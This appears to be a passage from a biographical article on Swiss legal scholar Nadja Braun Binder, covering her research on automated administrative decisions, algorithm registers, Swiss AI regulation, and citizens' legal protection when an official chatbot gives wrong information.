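The draft provision became Article 21 of the new Data Protection Act, which took effect on 1 September 2023. It still applies only to decisions based exclusively on automated processing. Federal authorities must label these decisions, and people can present their point of view and demand a human review. Neither right applies where Article 30(2) of the Administrative Procedure Act or another federal statute allows a decision without a prior hearing. Her criticisms of the draft, including the one about decision support, therefore also apply to the enacted text, as do the doubts about her claim that the right to human review adds nothing.

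In 2020 she had called the draft only a supposed legal basis for fully automated decisions. Braun Binder (2023) made the point again in *KI im öffentlichen Sektor*, a talk she gave four months before the act took effect. Article 21 regulates how an authority informs people, but permission to automate a decision has to come from the statute governing that subject, such as customs or insurance.

In her view, whether other uses of AI need a new statute depends on whether the authority is taking on a new task, whether the system affects people's rights and duties, and whether it restricts fundamental rights. Her examples of what was already possible were modest systems that make no decisions about individuals. The foreign ministry had a program that sorted incoming mail, and the Federal Chancellery, her former employer, had tried out software that assigned parliamentary motions to the responsible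 department. Other systems forecast storms or translated texts.

Under the new act, the Federal Council can also let an authority run trials that process sensitive personal data automatically before the necessary statute is in force. A statute must already provide for the task itself, the authority must keep any interference with fundamental rights to a minimum, and the test phase must be indispensable.

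*Staat, Mensch, Algorithmen*, an article she published in a Basel law journal in 2023, is about whether a digital state can do without human handling altogether. In her talk that year, she said she expected AI to replace human handling entirely only in rare cases. She thought authorities would be more likely to use AI to prepare decisions or to support the officials who make them. Article 21 does not require authorities to disclose such uses.

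## Joint studies, collaborators and public roles

Braun Binder has done much of her work on such undisclosed systems with others. Her most frequent partners are Florent Thouvenin, a professor of information law at the University of Zurich, her own research team in Basel, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. With the lawyer Catherine Egli, she wrote the chapter on Switzerland for AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*.

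### Algorithms that decide for us

TA-SWISS, a foundation that studies the social effects of new technologies, commissioned a broad assessment of AI, published as *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* by Christen and colleagues (2020). Braun Binder did the research on government, according to the University of Basel's *When Algorithms Decide for us*. The 360-page book has 18 authors and also covers work, education and research, consumption, and the media. Markus Christen of the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative led the project, with partners from the research institute Empa and the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

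The team studied the literature, held workshops and interviewed more than 300 international experts, according to Empa's *Opportunities and risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It made nine recommendations. The main message, according to the University of Zurich's *When algorithms decide in our favour*, is that public institutions and companies should use AI transparently, comprehensibly and under clear rules. This matters more for public institutions, because people who distrust a tax office's software can't switch to another office as they could with a shop.

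According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *When algorithms become decision makers*, the study also called for the media and the state to identify and disprove fake news. This is delicate for the Swiss authorities, who recommend how to vote on federal proposals and so could end up correcting their own opponents during a campaign. In 2021, Braun Binder, Urs Bieri and four others published a second TA-SWISS study, on the digitalisation of Swiss democracy.

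### The study for the Canton of Zurich

The State Chancellery of the Canton of Zurich asked for more practical advice on what would help cantonal offices use AI, what stood in their way and how to remove the obstacles. Braun Binder led the study, which her Basel team carried out with AlgorithmWatch and its co-founder Matthias Spielkamp. According to the University of Basel's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Public Administration*, they were to examine whether existing ethical guidelines were useful to cantonal offices and draw up a checklist for deciding whether a project needs a new legal basis. The 100-page report by Braun Binder, Spielkamp and colleagues (2021), *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*, is dated February. Its authors and the canton presented it to the public on 20 April.

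They proposed a public register of the algorithmic systems in use, much like the one Braun Binder had outlined in 2020. They also proposed a two-stage ethical assessment, which Loi presents in English in *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*. An office first completes a checklist on matters such as whether the system affects people's rights and duties or models their behaviour. If no answer indicates a risk, the study only recommends that the office keep a record of the answers. Otherwise the office must write a transparency report, and the checklist answers determine which questions the report must cover.

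This spares an office from writing a long report about harmless software. But the office assesses its own project, so an office that wants the software has a reason to call it low-risk. Outsiders could check that judgement only if the office also published its answers.

### What the canton did with it

In June 2021, three members of the cantonal parliament asked which recommendations the government would carry out. The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich (2021), the cantonal government, replied in *Anfrage (Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung des Kantons Zürich)* that it had no concrete plans to implement any of them, mainly because offices hardly used AI and did not use it at all in formal administrative procedures. The government also thought it was too early for new rules, because the technology was very young and its suitable uses in government had yet to emerge.

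The systems it listed as already in use were modest. On voting days, the statistical office predicted each commune's share of yes votes so that it could spot implausible results. The migration office used AI to plan staffing, and the police used it to organise large amounts of data. A "payout robot" at the unemployment fund followed rules written by people.

The government also listed far more serious possible future uses, including predicting how child protection cases would develop and whether offenders would reoffend. If rules on such systems come only after an office has started using them, the systems will already have affected some people. The government relied on the early legal check that its project management method requires, but the public does not see that check.

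The canton tried out the checklists. In a report with the same main title as the study, Ruiz Palmero, Stadler and colleagues (2023) describe a prototype that suggests which department should deal with a parliamentary motion. The State Chancellery handles 10 to 15 such motions a week. One algorithm learned from past motions and the departments that had dealt with them. Another compared the text of a motion with each department's official duties. There was plenty of good data on the departments but little on the offices within them, which had recorded their cases in different ways.

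According to the checklist, the project was low-risk. No motion in the trial concerned an individual, and the worst likely outcome was a delay after a motion went to the wrong department. The canton therefore did not have to write a transparency report. It had chosen this case partly because it raised no data protection problems, so the pilot tested the first stage of the assessment but not the second, the one that matters for risky systems.

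The register took longer. In May 2024 the Staatskanzlei Kanton Zürich (State Chancellery, 2024) still considered existing law largely sufficient and favoured only selective changes. One such change was part of a complete revision of the canton's information and data protection law. The Kanton Zürich's draft requires every public body to keep a public register of the algorithmic decision systems it uses.

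In January 2025, while the bill was before the cantonal parliament, Braun Binder and Abraham Bernstein, a computer scientist and co-author of the TA-SWISS study, taught a class for the parliament's members. *Die digitale Verwaltung* (Bernstein and Braun Binder, 2025) covered what a digital administration can do and what it is allowed to do. Parliament passed the law on 23 March 2026 by 153 votes to 24. Three weeks later the government approved a consultation on the details of the register (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Verordnung über die Information und den Datenschutz (Totalrevision)*, 2026). The law is not yet in force but, according to the data law website datenrecht.ch, is expected to take effect in mid-2027, about six years after the study.

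### A legal framework for AI

The position paper *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* covered Swiss law as a whole, including the rules for companies. Thouvenin, Christen and colleagues developed it in August 2021 at a three-day workshop in Balsthal, in the canton of Solothurn. The Digital Society Initiative paid for the workshop through its Strategy Lab. The 16 authors included Braun Binder, Bernstein, Spielkamp and Liliane Obrecht, a doctoral student in Basel. Two months before the workshop, Braun Binder, Thouvenin and four other lawyers had published an article on where Swiss law needed to change because of AI.

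The paper starts from the observation that algorithms rarely create entirely new problems. Some problems also exist when humans decide, and software only makes them easier to see. Others become more serious. Thouvenin and colleagues give the example of attempts to influence behaviour, which software can tailor to each person and extend to many more people.

The European Commission had proposed a general AI regulation that April. The position paper instead recommended that Switzerland make targeted changes to its existing laws. This lets courts keep working with familiar concepts such as discrimination and liability. But it requires careful work on many separate statutes, and the revision of the Data Protection Act had just shown how easily that work can be skipped.

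### Switzerland and the Council of Europe's convention

The federal government has since chosen a similar course, though this does not prove that the paper influenced it. On 12 February 2025, the government announced that it would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI (Swiss Federal Council, *AI regulation*, 2025). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that includes Switzerland and is separate from the European Union. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025 (Swiss Federal Administration, *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board*, 2026).

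Signing the convention does not in itself bind Switzerland, and the government wants to adapt Swiss law first. It plans to amend laws sector by sector where it can, and to make general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Under the original timetable of the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), a draft was due for consultation by the end of 2026. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update of 28 October, schedules the consultation for spring 2027. The draft is to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Parliament will deal with the bill only after the consultation, but thirty of its members have already formed a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

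Braun Binder criticised the Data Protection Act for leaving out software that only recommends a decision. The new law will close this gap if its transparency rules cover such software.

The government is also working on measures that are not legally binding. In October 2026, OFCOM published a guide with model text for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. Such codes are soft law, which Braun Binder studied in her habilitation thesis. They may improve how companies behave, but they are little help to someone challenging an authority's decision in court.

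### Other partnerships

Thouvenin and Braun Binder also run a project on comprehensible algorithms, which the University of Basel listed as ongoing in August 2026. With Obrecht and Stephanie Volz, they formed the core team behind five white papers. Three deal with manipulation, discrimination and data protection. The other two are about transparency, one through a public register (ITSL, 2024) and one through the reasons given for decisions (ITSL, 2024). Braun Binder's ideas for a register came out of a 2019 workshop at ITSL, the Zurich centre. A register lets journalists and researchers see which systems exist, while reasons help the person who received the decision.

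Besides their article on algorithmic checks of Swiss tax returns, Braun Binder and Obrecht wrote a piece in French on automation and risk management in the cantonal tax offices. The cantons assess the federal income tax as well as their own taxes, so the chance that a return is examined more closely may depend partly on which canton's software processes it.

In 2024, Braun Binder and Egli wrote about Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which set the requirements for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in recruitment, policing and decisions on public benefits. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation and automatic logs. Their makers must supply instructions, design the systems so that humans can oversee them, and ensure they are accurate and secure. The act also applies to Swiss companies that sell such systems in the EU.

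Braun Binder worked with Alfred Früh and several engineers on two studies of mobility data for the Federal Roads Office, both published in 2023. Früh, Braun Binder and Robert Schibli also wrote three articles on the subject. One is about reusing data from services that combine several means of transport in one trip. Such data are useful for planning, but they can also reveal where a person lives, works and spends the night.

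Her main collaborator on political rights is Andreas Glaser, a public lawyer in Zurich. In 2021 they analysed the postponement of elections and popular votes during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 they and her doctoral supervisor, Andreas Kley, helped write the second edition of a handbook on democratic rights in Switzerland. Since that year she, Glaser and two colleagues have also edited an online commentary on the federal law on political rights, a law she used to apply at the Federal Chancellery.

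### When an authority's chatbot is wrong

In May 2024, Braun Binder, Obrecht and Grace Wittmer published an article on whether citizens have any legal protection if they rely on wrong information from official chatbots. In 2021, the Zurich government had named chatbots for standard questions as a possible use of AI.

Suppose a homeowner asks the chatbot on his commune's website whether he needs a permit for a garden shed, giving its size and distance from the boundary. The chatbot answers no, so he builds the shed. The commune then orders him to remove it because he did need a permit.

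Article 9 of the Swiss Constitution protects people who rely in good faith on what an authority tells them. The courts have developed a test for wrong information:

- The authority gave the information without reservation and about a specific case.
- It was responsible for the matter, or the citizen had good reason to think so.
- The citizen could not easily recognise the mistake.
- Relying on the information, the citizen did something that cannot be undone without loss.
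- The law has not changed since then.
- The public interest in applying the law correctly does not outweigh the citizen's reliance on the information.

The homeowner has spent money on the shed, and he cannot be expected to know the building rules. Since the chatbot was on the commune's website, he could also assume the commune was responsible for its answers. But a court might find the chatbot had only given general information, like a leaflet, even though he had described his own case. He would also have to prove what it wrote, which is difficult if he did not save the conversation. A neighbour's interest in keeping the boundary clear could count against him too.

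The biggest obstacle is the common chatbot warning that answers may be wrong. If a court treats this as a reservation, the homeowner will probably lose, however precise the answer was. The commune would then save the cost of staffing an information desk, while citizens carried the risk of the chatbot's mistakes. It would be fairer to give a general warning little weight when the chatbot answers a specific question with a clear yes or no. A warning to confirm the answer with the building office before starting work would deserve more weight.

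If the homeowner wins, the commune may have to let the shed stand or compensate him. A wrong answer from an official raises the same legal questions, but a faulty chatbot can give the same wrong answer to hundreds of people before anyone notices.

### University office and outside roles

The Senate of the University of Basel elected Braun Binder Vice President for People & Culture on 23 March 2023, and she took office that August. The post takes up half her working time, according to the University of Basel's *Nadja Braun Binder appointed Vice President for People & Culture* (2023). Her office is responsible for human resources, organisational culture and alumni. In August 2026 her faculty profile still listed her as vice president and as co-head of e-PIAF, a Basel research centre whose website hosts the white papers.

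In November 2025 the University of Basel listed Braun Binder as a member of the Federal Statistical Commission and of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland's advisory board. She also advised Swissmedic 4.0, a digital initiative of the Swiss medicines regulator, and sat on the board of trustees of Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy. The profile of August 2026 lists no roles outside the university, so she may have given some of them up.
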